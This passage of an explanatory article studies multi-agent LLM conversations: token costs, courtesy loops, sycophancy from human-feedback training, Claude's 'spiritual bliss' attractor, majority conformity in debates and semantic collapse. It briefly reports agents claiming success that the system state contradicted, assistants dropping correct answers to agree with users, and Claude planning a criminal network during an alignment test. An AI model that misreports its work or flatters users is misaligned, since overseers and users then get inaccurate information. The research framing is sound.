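With 100 messages of 200 tokens each, this comes to 200 × 4,950 = 990,000 tokens of rereading, although the agents write only 20,000. Doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples the rereading. Li and colleagues say they capped conversations at 40 messages because of this quadratic growth.

| Conversation | Tokens written | Tokens reread |
|---|---|---|
| 40 messages of 200 tokens | 8,000 | 156,000 |
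| 100 messages of 200 tokens | 20,000 | 990,000 |
| 200 messages of 200 tokens | 40,000 | 3,980,000 |
| 100 messages of 200 tokens, then 100 goodbyes of 2 tokens | 20,200 | 2,999,900 |

The last row shows how much reading a farewell loop requires, even when the farewells are short. The hundred goodbyes add only 200 tokens of text, but an agent rereads the 20,000 tokens of finished work before writing each one. The goodbyes therefore require about twice as much reading as the work itself did.

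These totals leave out the agents' instructions, which the model also reads every time. Instructions of 1,000 tokens add 100,000 tokens over 100 messages. Many services charge less for text they have processed recently, but the number of tokens still grows with the square of the conversation's length. Showing the agents only the ten latest messages cuts the rereading for 100 messages to 189,000 tokens, and after the first ten messages the total grows in proportion to length. However, the agents then no longer see the original task unless the program repeats it.

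### Ways to end the conversation

An end-of-conversation tool or code word lets the agents stop when they have finished, but only if they remember to use it and correctly judge that the work is done. *CAMEL*'s instructions forbid the user agent to send the code word before the assistant has solved the task, but this is hard to guarantee. In several cases in *Agents of Chaos*, agents reported success when the state of the system contradicted their reports. Requiring both agents to signal gives some protection against stopping too early, but if each remembers to signal 90% of the time, independently of the other, both do so only 81% of the time. If either agent can end the conversation, the chance that at least one signals is 99%, but one mistaken agent can cut the other off.

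Letting agents not reply works well for agents that stay available for new messages, because the conversation can go quiet without being closed. OpenClaw, the software behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, does something similar for routine checks. By default, it prompts each agent every 30 minutes to look for anything that needs attention. An agent with nothing to report still writes a reply, but the reply is a fixed code that the software discards, so nobody has to answer it.

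The agents had no such option in ordinary chat. When a researcher pressed Ash over a breach of privacy, it said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but then replied whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that it had no way to mute incoming messages. Silence can also cause problems, because an agent can't tell whether a quiet partner has finished, has crashed or is waiting for an answer. Two agents may each wait for the other, leaving the work unfinished. A periodic check like OpenClaw's can restart them, but it gives them more to read.

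A program can limit turns, tokens or money, which ends the conversation even if the agents never decide to stop. However, the limit cuts off a difficult problem that needs one more message just as it cuts off a courtesy loop. The hundred goodbyes would barely count toward a limit on written tokens, but a limit that includes the tokens agents read would stop them. A spending limit on a whole account, like the one that finally stopped Ratliff's agents, also halts any useful work the account is paying for.

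Ratliff later used a script that made the agents take turns and limited the number of turns per meeting. He could also tell them to wrap up before their turns ran out, so the meeting wouldn't end in the middle of an idea. An eight-turn meeting with four agents cost him 40 cents. The agents still wasted some turns complimenting each other's ideas.

A person, another model or a fixed rule can end the exchange when the agents don't. *CAMEL*'s program, for instance, ends a conversation after three rounds in which the user agent gives no instruction. This rule would catch a courtesy loop even if the wording kept changing, but it would also stop agents that had good reason to discuss a plan for three rounds. A model acting as referee could make finer distinctions, but it uses extra tokens to read the conversation. In the example of 100 messages, a check after every tenth message adds 110,000 tokens,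 or about 11%, and may let a loop run for up to ten messages before the referee stops it.

Whoever ends the exchange needs control over the program. Ratliff's pleas failed because they arrived as ordinary messages, and each one gave the agents something new to answer. A third party can also misjudge the situation. One owner shut down Flux when a person was driving the exchange.

If the program saves the conversation, cutting it off doesn't have to destroy the work. AutoGen erases the history by default when a developer restarts the chat, but AG2's instructions explain how to keep it and continue. The agents can then resume the unfinished task, although they have to reread all their earlier messages, including the thank-yous.

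## How agreement and praise escalate

Agreement can escalate while two agents still have something to discuss, much earlier than courtesy loops, which start when the agents have finished their work. The usual explanation begins with sycophancy and how post-training encourages it.

### Where the habit comes from

Many developers train assistants with human feedback. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r. The predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

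1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. In theory, the best result under that penalty is a model that gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty.

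Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters pick the agreeing one 55% of the time. The gap in scores is then ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If the starting model wrote each answer half the time and β is 0.1, training makes the agreeing answer exp(2.0), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so the assistant agrees 88% of the time. Real training never reaches this ideal result exactly, but it can clearly turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency to agree.

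In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed a large set of human comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. People sometimes even preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. All five assistants in the study were sycophantic and would, for instance, give up a correct answer when the user questioned it. However, one model that the researchers followed through training was already sycophantic before training on such comparisons began, so the comparisons can't be the only cause.

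Sycophancy can vary between models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. But reducing sycophancy may not be enough in a long conversation, because it did not stop semantic collapse in Kong and colleagues' experiment.

### Why two agreeable agents need no encouragement

A person usually wants something from an assistant, so if it praises a weak plan, the person may notice that the plan doesn't work, get tired of the compliments, change the subject or leave. A second assistant in the person's place rarely does any of this, because it has the same habit of agreeing, has no plan of its own that could fail, and is prompted by each compliment to return one.

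A simple feedback model shows how much the partner matters. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let w(t) be the warmth of message t on some scale, and suppose that

w(t+1) = g · w(t) + b

Here g is the gain, the share of the last message's warmth that carries over into the reply, and b is the warmth an agent adds on its own. With g = 0.8 and b = 1, a conversation that starts at 0 reaches a warmth of about 4.5 after ten turns and levels off at b/(1 − g) = 5. With g = 1.1 and b = 0, each reply is 10% warmer than the last, so after 30 turns the warmth has grown by a factor of 1.1³⁰, or about 17. This growth can't continue forever because a message has room for only so many superlatives. The agents must eventually either stay at the maximum or start writing a different kind of message.

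When the two speakers have different gains, the gains multiply. If an agent with a gain of 1.1 talks to a person with a gain of 0.8, each exchange multiplies the warmth by 0.88. After fifteen exchanges, or thirty messages, about 15% of the initial warmth is left. Over the same thirty messages with a copy of itself, the agent would have reached the 17-fold increase. So an assistant can seem sensible in tests with people and still escalate with its own copy.

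In the model, a bias, b, builds up only if the conversation retains it. With b = 0.1 and a gain of 0.8, warmth that starts at 0 never exceeds 0.5. With a gain of exactly 1, it rises by 0.1 every turn and reaches 3 after thirty turns. A small bias therefore explains little escalation unless the gain is close to 1 or higher.

### Claude talking to Claude

The best-known case comes from the *System Card* (2025) in which Anthropic described Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and the tests it ran on them before release. Anthropic connected two instances of Opus 4 and gave them very little direction, such as telling them only that they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence.

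The conversations then moved through similar stages. The instances thanked each other profusely, and their messages became spiritual or poetic. By turn 30, most of the conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, and they often contained Sanskrit, strings of emoji or messages made of empty space. In Anthropic's published example, the agents first propose comparing their experiences as AI models. Halfway through, one says the other's words bring tears to "metaphorical eyes". Near the end, one writes the word "Silence" in brackets and the other replies "Perfect stillness".

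Anthropic also counted words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" and "dance" appeared in all but one or two. For emoji, the share of conversations containing a symbol is a much better guide to typical behaviour than the average count. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but only 16.5% of the conversations contained it, and one conversation accounted for 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 uses.

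Agents given tasks could also reach the same state. In automated tests of alignment, Anthropic gave Claude specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, and about 13% of these interactions reached the state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. Claude began by planning a criminal network that used dead drops and laundered cryptocurrency, and ended with Buddhist phrases about a gateless gate. The lower rate suggests that having a task prevents this drift to some extent, but the agents in these tests also had a different partner and different instructions, which may have affected the rate.

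In *Claude Finds God*, an interview about this research at Anthropic, Bowman and Fish describe how a conversation on an ordinary subject reaches a blissful state. According to Bowman, the models discuss the subject until they reach a natural stopping point, become grateful for the conversation, and go on from there. He also seeded some conversations to produce the apocalyptic prophecies that people had posted online from earlier conversations between Claudes, but he got almost none, and the blissful state kept appearing instead. This is reasonably good evidence for an attractor in the modest sense, since different openings led to the same pattern, though some prompts could still steer the agents away from it.

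When the instances could leave, they usually left after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically left before the spiritual language, emoji and silence began. The model thus seems to produce the early stages on its own, but to reach the late ones only when a program keeps prompting it for another message.

### How newer models end

Anthropic later repeated the experiment with several generations of Claude. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long, between two instances that had received some version of the instruction to act freely. The endings differ sharply:

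| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Ecstatic affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to conclude | 55% |

From the 4.5 generation onwards, none of the 200 conversations for each model had the blissful ending, so the true rate for each is probably below 1.5%. The rate for Opus 4.1 was 32%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 39%, so the change is much too large to be chance. The 32% does not show that Opus 4.1 had already improved on Opus 4, for which the 2025 system card reported "most", because that card counts conversations in which certain themes had appeared by turn 30, while the later card sorts conversations by how they ended.

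The subjects also changed from model to model. Consciousness was the main subject of 72% of the conversations between instances of Sonnet 4, but of fewer than 5% of those between instances of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether the exchange was a performance (46%). Half of the Mythos Preview conversations centred on uncertainty, and its instances often began by asking each other for an unrehearsed account of their experience. Conversations averaged 1,306 emoji for Opus 4.1, 0.2 for Opus 4.5 and 37 for Mythos Preview.

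The praise became less extravagant, but Anthropic observed that conversations between all of these models still lacked direction when there was no outside objective. Some pairs invented a small task, but its structure faded within a few turns. In one conversation, two instances of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together, agreed to finish, and then kept exchanging emoji and farewells. One promised to let the next symbol be the last word, but when its partner thanked it, it replied with a turtle emoji.

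It is unclear whether the pattern has changed again. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) nor its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists a section on conversations between instances in its table of contents. Both have long chapters on model welfare, where Anthropic had reported the Opus 4 conversations, but the listed topics are interviews, preferences and the emotions that models express in training and use.

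### Why bliss?

The most widely discussed explanation is that repetition magnifies a small bias. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander (2025) compares the conversations to an experiment with images. When people asked ChatGPT to reproduce a picture, then to reproduce each copy in turn, hundreds of times, the people in it turned into grotesque caricatures of Black people. Alexander suggests that the model has a very slight bias towards adding diversity, which is invisible in one picture but accumulates when each copy starts from the last. On this account, Claude has a slight bias towards spiritual subjects because Anthropic trained it to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the nearest human character with those traits is "kind of a hippie". A question about the genetics of flatworms still gets an ordinary answer because it keeps the reply on topic, but two Claudes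 talking without a set topic drift further towards spiritual subjects at every turn.

Bowman finds this about right. Fish isn't surprised that two copies should push each other to some extreme, but he says he would not have guessed that they would reach this one so consistently. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, pointed out that if each agent exaggerates what the other has written, the conversation should become more and more manic, yet it winds down into calm and then near-silence. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation would not predict these changes. The feedback model can't predict them either, because its single number can only rise, fall, level off or alternate. Amplification could explain the escalation, while something else, such as having nothing left to add, could explain the quiet that follows.

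Another test in the Mythos Preview card involved only one agent, to which a user repeatedly sent the word "hi". For about seven turns, the model's replies expressed puzzlement. They then settled into some form of entertainment, often a story with a growing cast of animals, which became more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji or another "hi". The user never praised the story or added to it. A model can therefore escalate by building on its own earlier messages, and a partner contributes a good deal just by not stopping it. The replies followed the same pattern of growth and shrinkage without any talk of consciousness or gratitude, which suggests that the shape of a conversation and its subject have separate causes.

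Another possible explanation is that the models prefer the state. On this account, a model normally satisfies its preferences by helping a user, and without a user it turns to whatever else satisfies them. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, an online post that sets out three explanations, rates this one as less likely than conversational dynamics. One reader of the post argued that Anthropic had practically proved that models prefer the state. When the company showed Claude Opus 4 transcripts of its own conversations, the model described them as positive, joyous states, if it had experiences at all, and concluded that they should continue.

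A commenter on the post objects that describing a state as joyous is different from steering towards it. Claude may have little insight into its own workings, and it would probably describe plenty of other conversations as joyous too. Another reason for caution comes from Eleos AI Research, which interviewed Opus 4 for Anthropic and found that small changes in the prompt could make the model insist that it was a person or largely dismiss the idea that it had any welfare. The commenter also points to Anthropic's experiment on task preferences, in which Claude repeatedly chose between two tasks and one of the highest-rated was writing a guide to building a cheap water filter. If preferences drive the conversations, the commenter argues, two Claudes left to talk freely should be designing water filters. The objection is fair, but the example is selective, because another of the highest-rated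 tasks was writing a short poem about a complex philosophical concept, which is fairly close to what the agents ended up writing.

The early exits are harder to reconcile with a preference for the state, because agents that wanted to reach it could have stayed, and they usually left. The agents may not have foreseen where the conversation was heading, or a habit of concluding politely may have outweighed the preference. In either case, the preference would be weaker or less informed than the explanation requires.

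Another possible explanation comes from *The Void*, an essay that Bowman and Fish discuss. It argues that developers never properly defined the character they train a language model to play. The model fills the gap with patterns from human writing, whatever it learns in post-training, and its own guesses about the character. A user and a task normally settle most of the details. Two assistants with complete freedom have neither, so they may fall back on the most familiar subject for a private conversation between AIs, whether they are conscious. This last step is an inference, but it would explain the choice of subject, which amplification alone does not. Bowman considers the framing useful, while Fish warns that it can go too far, because a character that persists across many situations may itself be a kind of agent.

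The character account also fits the differences between models. Ko and Geiping found that debates between instances of the same model ended in regions that depended more on the model than on the topic. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post about informal experiments with several models, describes one that produced policy documents with no philosophy and another that spent 30–50% of its turns on theatrical goodbyes. The post also reports a test of the theory that long conversations push a model out of its assistant role and back towards the habits it had before post-training. The test used OLMo, whose developers publish versions saved at different stages of training. One set of conversations fell into a two-step cycle of empty assistant phrases by turn 11 at the latest. Those phrases belong to the assistant role, so the theory looks doubtful, at least in this case.

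The explanations overlap, and more than one could be true, but experiments could help distinguish them. Researchers could let a conversation become warm, then replace one agent's messages with polite but neutral ones. The other agent's warmth should fade if amplification between the partners is responsible, whereas an agent that prefers the warm state should keep steering back to it. Researchers could also let an agent give up a task it rates highly to continue the conversation, which only a preference would give it a reason to do. To test the character account, they could describe the two characters in detail, keep everything else the same and see whether the ending changes. Comparing released models can't replace these experiments because, as Bowman points out, versions of Claude differ in pretraining, post-training and much else at once.

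### When agreement costs the right answer

Researchers can measure how much damage agreement does in debates about factual questions, but not in these conversations, because there is no correct level of warmth. In a typical multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again for one or more rounds. The exchange is meant to correct mistakes.

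Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, worked out when this hope fails. They assume that each answer reflects some underlying concept θ, which may be a correct understanding of the question or a misconception. An agent that reads the question x and the replies z₁ to zₙ responds as though it had weighed the concepts like this:

P(θ | x, z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ P(θ | x) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ)

The first factor is what the agent would believe from the question alone. Each of the others measures how well a reply fits the concept. Multiplying the factors treats the replies as independent evidence, given the concept.

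Suppose an agent is 80% sure of the right answer, so its odds are 4 to 1, and each reply doubles the odds of the answer given in that reply. Two wrong replies bring the odds down to even. Four bring them to 1 to 4, and the agent gives the right answer only 20% of the time. But if all four replies come from instances of one model with the same misconception, they contain little more information than a single reply, and the agent should count them as about one. The odds would then be 2 to 1, and the agent would still give the right answer 67% of the time.

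Estornell and Liu prove that when agents have similar abilities or give similar answers, the shared answer can outweigh both the question and any dissent, and the debate converges on the majority opinion. If the majority holds a misconception learned from shared training data, the debate is likely to settle on it. This doesn't require flattery, since agents that otherwise weigh evidence sensibly will still converge if they treat agreement among copies as independent evidence.

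Following the majority is often a good policy. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. But on a question where each is right only 30% of the time, as with a common misconception, the majority is right 22% of the time. Instances of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so following the majority helps them less on easy questions. And if a debate only finds the majority opinion, the agents could skip it and vote on their opening answers.

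The theorem describes an idealised case and is most informative about large groups of near-identical agents, whereas debates often use three to five agents. It also treats an argument only as evidence of the concept behind it. A real argument can do more, such as point out an arithmetic error that the other agents can check for themselves. Whether agents use arguments this way has to be tested experimentally.

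In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) put agents of different ability into the same debates, using GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions that tested common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. In some cases the debates made the answers less accurate, even when the more capable models outnumbered the weaker ones. Agents frequently abandoned correct answers after reading a partner's flawed reasoning, which they tended to agree with rather than challenge.

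The arithmetic of switching makes this loss more likely than it seems. If a share a of the answers is right, agents with right answers abandon them with probability p, and agents with wrong answers correct them with probability q, then the share of right answers after the next round is

a(1 − p) + (1 − a)q

Debate can lower accuracy even when agents are more likely to change wrong answers than right ones. Suppose 80% of the answers are right at first, and agents abandon 15% of the right answers and correct 40% of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 76%, because there were four times as many right answers to lose. For a given correction rate, the higher the initial accuracy, the smaller the share of right answers agents can abandon before accuracy falls.

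The models were small or inexpensive, and the newest dated from 2024, so current models may give in at a different rate. The study still gives reason not to treat a growing consensus as a sign of accuracy. It also shows that having a majority of capable models does not guarantee a good result, a finding that Estornell and Liu's theorem does not cover.

### Telling persuasion from conformity

An agent can be right to change its answer. Suppose one library agent proposes opening six days a week, and its partner replies that six eight-hour days need 48 staff hours when the library has 40. The first agent should give way. If the partner writes only "I really feel that five days is the right choice", the first agent has no such reason to give way, even though five days is correct. Agreement is justified when it depends on the reasons in the conversation, and it is conformity when it depends on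 the fact that others agree, how many they are, or how confident or friendly they sound. Accuracy alone can't separate the two, because a conforming agent is right whenever its partners are.

Researchers can separate the effect of arguments from the effect of agreement and praise by changing one thing at a time. They can show an agent the same answer with and without its reasons, or replace a sound argument with a flawed one of the same length and tone. They can have three agents repeat an argument that one agent made earlier, which should hardly move an agent that has already considered it. They can also ask the agent again in a fresh context that contains the arguments but not the names, the praise or the number of supporters. If it goes back to its old answer, the arguments probably didn't change its mind.

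A useful measure is how often an agent changes its position after a sound objection minus how often it does so after a flawed one. An agent that switches 60% of the time for sound objections and 10% for flawed ones scores 50 points. One that switches 70% and 65% of the time scores only 5, although it accepts more of the sound objections. An agent that disagrees with everything scores zero because it never switches. A debate that mixes agreeable and contrary agents could contain plenty of argument even if none of them responds to reasons.

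## How messages in new words come to say the same thing

Two agents can stop making progress even without trading compliments or repeating sentences, because they keep rewording the same few ideas. Kong and colleagues studied this pattern, called semantic collapse, in ten models and in conversations of up to 1,000 rounds. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, they also tested thirteen kinds of intervention, none of which reliably restored variety.

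### Three agents in an infinite space

In the standard experiment, the agents were three copies of one model with no task, roles or reward. Each agent's instructions contained a name, the sentence "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules", and an invitation to take any action, alone or with others. The agents acted in random order each round, at a temperature of 0.9 and with at most 200 tokens per message. Another model, GPT-4-mini, sorted the messages and chose which ones to send to the other agents for a reaction, but it added nothing to the conversation.

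Kong and colleagues did not run the same tests on all ten models. Five of them completed three runs of 1,000 rounds each: Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Most interventions were tested in 200-round runs of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini, Phi-4 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Kong and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B mainly for experiments that required access to a model's internals, and two community-made "uncensored" models to test whether safety training was the cause. They tried no intervention on Terra or Sonnet 5, so their claim about interventions rests on Luna and several older or smaller models.

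Each stretch of ten rounds was turned into an embedding. The distance within a run is measured between each stretch and that run's first ten rounds, and the distance between runs is measured between stretches at the same position in two separate runs.

### More words at the same distance

By round 500 the agents had used an average of 3,572 different words, and they were still adding new ones at the end. Their messages' distance from the opening rose early in the run and then levelled off. It averaged 0.192 over the last 500 rounds, with no significant trend.

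Vocabulary grows largely because the transcript gets longer, so it is a poor sign that agents are exploring. Kong and colleagues calculated that a program picking words at random, at the frequencies the agents used, would have produced 3,382 different words by round 500, about 5% fewer than the agents did. The difference was larger in the last 200 rounds, when the agents produced 0.70 new words per 100, against 0.35 for random picking.

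The levelling-off starts early enough to forecast. The researchers fitted this curve to the distance from the opening in the first 50 rounds:

d(t) = D (1 − e^(−γ(t − 1)))

Here t is the round, D is the distance at which the curve levels off, and γ sets how fast the curve approaches D. With D = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, the distance is 0 in the first round, 0.19 in the eleventh and 0.298 in the fiftieth. The fitted curves' predictions of the average distance in rounds 951 to 1,000 had a typical error of 0.060 and accounted for about half of the variation between runs.

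This levelling-off doesn't by itself show that the conversations narrowed. A conversation that took up a new subject every ten rounds would also reach a steady distance from its opening, though probably a larger one. Measures that don't depend on the opening give better evidence of narrowing. One of these, the Vendi Score, was used to estimate the effective number of different fragments in random samples of ten short fragments. That number fell only slightly, from 7.2 in the first third of a run to 7.0 in the last third. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, showed a larger drop, from an effective 2.4 topics per stretch during the first 100 rounds to 1.6 during the last 100. The drop persisted when the researchers changed the number of topics in the model and its random starting point.

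The conversations also didn't all end up alike. When Kong and colleagues grouped stretches of conversation by similarity, the groups matched individual runs much more closely than they matched stages of the conversation. Each run tended to stay in its own region, though the regions were close together. A classifier trained on shorter runs still correctly identified the model behind 97% of the rounds in the long ones. In the modest sense of "attractor", there is good evidence that the patterns persist, but only loose evidence that separate runs reach the same pattern.

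### What Reddit adds

To compare the agents with people, Kong and colleagues randomly chose six questions from AskReddit, a forum where anyone can answer. They gave the same questions to groups of agents from four model families and kept 20,000 tokens of each continuation. On average, a 200-token window was 0.507 away from the first window in the human discussions and 0.367 away in the agents' conversations, a difference of 0.140 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.160). In samples of twenty fragments, the Vendi Score was about 11 for people and 5 for agents. GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest of the four models, stayed closest to its opening. These distances aren't comparable with the 0.192, which comes from much longer texts, because a text's length can affect its embedding.

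In a larger comparison, distance from the opening message levelled off more in 2,000 Reddit threads than in the agents' conversations, so a plateau alone is not a sign of collapse. The second Reddit comment was already 0.690 away from the first, and the distance rose only to 0.748 by the 92nd comment. Over the same number of messages, the agents' distance rose from 0.283 to 0.458. The difference between people and agents is that people range farther from the opening.

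Reddit is also an unusual kind of conversation, because many people answer a question without reading the other answers and draw on separate experiences. Adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the difference only from 0.140 to 0.126. But each group of agents had three members and the Reddit discussions had more, so this adjustment depends heavily on the statistical model. A comparison with three people talking to each other for hours would be more convincing.

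### Thirteen interventions

The table gives the outcome of every intervention. "Lower" and "higher" mean a statistically significant difference from the standard set-up after the researchers' correction for multiple comparisons. If an intervention involved several models or settings, the table counts the comparisons.

| Change | Tested on | Distance within runs | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
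| Temperature of 0, 0.5, 1.2 or 2 | 4 models | 1 of 16 lower | 4 of 16 lower |
| Messages of up to 1,500 tokens | 4 models | No clear change | 3 of 4 lower |
| No long-term memory | GPT-4-mini | No clear change | Lower |
| More varied choice of memories | 4 models | No clear change | 2 of 4 lower |
| Other prompts, including personas and orders not to repeat | 4 models | 3 of 22 lower | 11 of 22 lower |
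| Three different models together | GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 | No clear change | Lower |
| "Uncensored" models | 2 models | No clear change | 1 of 2 lower |
| Steering against sycophancy | Llama 3 8B | No clear change | No clear change |
| Word choice that avoids recent content | Llama 3 8B | No clear change | Lower |
| Training for diversity | Qwen 7B | Higher, mostly from an early jump | Higher, through nonsense |
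| 1, 5 or 10 agents | 4 models | No clear change | 5 of 11 lower |
| Other software (AutoGen, AgentSociety) | 5 models | No clear change | 3 of 8 lower |
| Unrelated text every 30 rounds | GPT-4-mini | No clear change | No clear change |

Of 73 comparisons between runs, 32 show a significant fall and only one shows a rise. Some of the falls probably have ordinary causes. A prompt that gives every run the same biographies or brainstorming assignment also gives the runs more in common. Longer texts, such as those made up of 1,500-token messages, may also have more similar embeddings whatever they are about.

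The method for avoiding recent content targeted repetition most directly. It penalized any word that would bring the new message closer to recent ones, using up to six of them. Distance between runs still fell, from 0.214 to 0.108. However, the method removed a source of variety because it always picked the word with the best score, whereas the standard agents drew words at random.

Raising the temperature to 2 multiplied the agents' vocabulary but didn't make their messages more varied in meaning. The distance in meaning between runs fell by 0.34 for Phi-4 and 0.25 for GPT-4-mini, while DeepSeek-V3 and Luna showed no significant change. Within runs, the distance fell significantly only for Phi-4. The transcripts mix bits of code, several languages and invented words, and Kong and colleagues suggest that agents can't develop a line of thought from text like this. Averaging may also contribute,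 since ten rounds of random words probably look much the same from one run to another.

For the steering experiment, the researchers recorded Llama's internal state on answers that matched a person's stated views and on answers that didn't. They used the average difference as a direction for sycophancy and pushed the model the opposite way while it wrote. The matching answer was typically about 4.6 times as probable as the other one before steering and 1.9 times as probable afterwards, a 58% reduction on the researchers' logarithmic scale.

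The steered agents' distances rose by only 0.022 within runs and 0.010 between them. The steering did make the model contrary. When asked whether it agreed that 2+2=4, it began with "No" and then called the statement a mathematical fact. Together, these results are decent evidence that flattery isn't the main cause of the plateau in Llama 3 8B. But the model still favoured agreement, and the test measured agreement with people's opinions in survey questions, which may differ from going along with another agent's ideas.

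In the training experiment, Qwen 7B wrote six candidate messages at a time, and each received a reward of

r = 0.7 ln(1 − s₁) + 0.3 ln(1 − s₂)

Here s₁ is the message's similarity to the last two rounds and to what the other agents were writing, and s₂ is its similarity to the first three rounds. A message with s₁ = 0.8 and s₂ = 0.6 scores −1.40, and one with s₁ = 0.3 and s₂ = 0.2 scores −0.32. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like those that scored higher.

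This reward doesn't check whether a message makes sense. A separate penalty discouraged the model from straying too far from its original behaviour, but it wasn't enough to prevent nonsense. In one run the agents wrote "next step" over and over in English and Chinese among random symbols, and in another they kept returning to the word "mathematical". Since each run had its own nonsense, the distance between runs rose by 0.259. The distance from the opening rose by 0.403, but most of that was an early jump. Measured from the second stretch instead, the rise was 0.094 and not significant. The experiment shows that gibberish can satisfy this reward, but not what would happen if the reward also required coherence.

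### Why it might happen

Kong and colleagues propose that a closed loop works a little like repeated training on a model's own output. Agents read text in which some words and ideas are already common, then write text that makes those words and ideas even more common. Unusual ideas become less likely to reappear. The researchers support this with three observations, only one of which comes from an experiment.

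In that experiment, a single agent responded only to its own earlier messages for 200 rounds. Its distance from the opening also levelled off, and did not differ significantly from that of three agents in any of the four models. The plateau therefore does not require an exchange between agents or politeness towards a partner. The lone agents also used fewer different words than groups, whose growing vocabulary makes it harder for a reader to notice that they are stuck.

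The evidence about rare words is correlational. Kong and colleagues took the most and least frequent words from the first 40 rounds of each run and checked which were still in use at round 200. About 92% of the frequent words survived, but only 17% of the rare ones did. Much of this gap would appear in any text. If an agent used a word once in the first four stretches and kept using it at the same average rate, the probability of finding it in the last stretch would be 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. Kong and colleagues report no such chance baseline for the lost words, so it is unclear how much of the loss needs explaining.

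The evidence about copying comes from one model, Llama 3 8B. The researchers fed it finished transcripts and examined its induction heads, which copy earlier patterns. In 759 places where such a pattern appeared, the usual next word was Llama's top prediction 61% of the time. The heads that copied most strongly also attended somewhat more to old continuations as the conversation went on (p = 0.038). Nobody switched these heads off to see whether the plateau disappeared, and nobody looked inside the larger models.

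Even if the heads strengthen, they explain repeated wording better than repeated meaning in new words. Copying may work at a more abstract level, or agents may keep returning to the subjects to which the model assigns the highest probability. Kong and colleagues also cite results from information theory, such as the data processing inequality, as analogies rather than as proof that collapse must happen.

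### What three runs can rule out

Most interventions had only three runs per model, so "no significant improvement" is weak evidence of no improvement. The standard error of the distance between runs at a given point averaged 0.066 with three runs and 0.033 with six. With three runs per condition, the difference between two conditions at a given point has to exceed about 0.18 to be significant. Averaging over a whole run helps, but less than it would if neighbouring stretches didn't resemble each other.

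The anti-repetition prompt told agents to treat their memories as a blacklist and to change at least three things each time, such as the subject, the setting and the format. The distance from the opening rose in all four models, by between 0.02 and 0.09. No rise was significant on its own, but the average rise was 0.054 with a standard error of about 0.019, which would ordinarily count as significant. The same calculation for AutoGen gives a rise of 0.085 with a standard error of about 0.027.

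Picking out these two after seeing the results makes them look stronger than they are, and standard errors from so few runs are often too small. Neither change made separate runs differ more. But the data are compatible with a moderate benefit from both, so the abstract's "did not reliably restore" is more accurate than a claim that nothing worked. The significant falls also deserve some caution, because three runs make three pairs and each run belongs to two of them, so the pairs aren't independent.

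Staying close to the opening of a conversation can also be good. If three library agents spend 200 rounds discussing the library's hours, their messages should stay near that subject, yet they would score worse for it on a measure of distance from the opening. This matters most in the AskReddit comparison, where the agents may have kept to the question while people told stories and made jokes. It matters less in the standard experiment, which gave the agents no subject.

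But having no subject is also a problem. The instructions put assistants in an empty space without a user, a problem or any reason to stop. Phi-4's conversations fell into two groups. The typical words of one were "information", "response", "clarity" and "clarify", and those of the other included "feedback", "implement" and "improvement". The agents seem to have talked like assistants waiting for a request. The narrower range in the AskReddit experiment suggests that giving agents a subject doesn't fully solve this. A task offers more than a subject because it gives agents something to find out and a way to tell whether they have made progress.

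### Groups that have ideas to produce

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss 20 research topics and write a proposal at the end of each discussion. They ran 50 separate discussions per topic in every set-up, mostly with DeepSeek-V3, and compared the proposals. Five experts also judged pairs of proposal sets for diversity, and the Vendi Score, a measure of diversity, matched their judgments 87% of the time.

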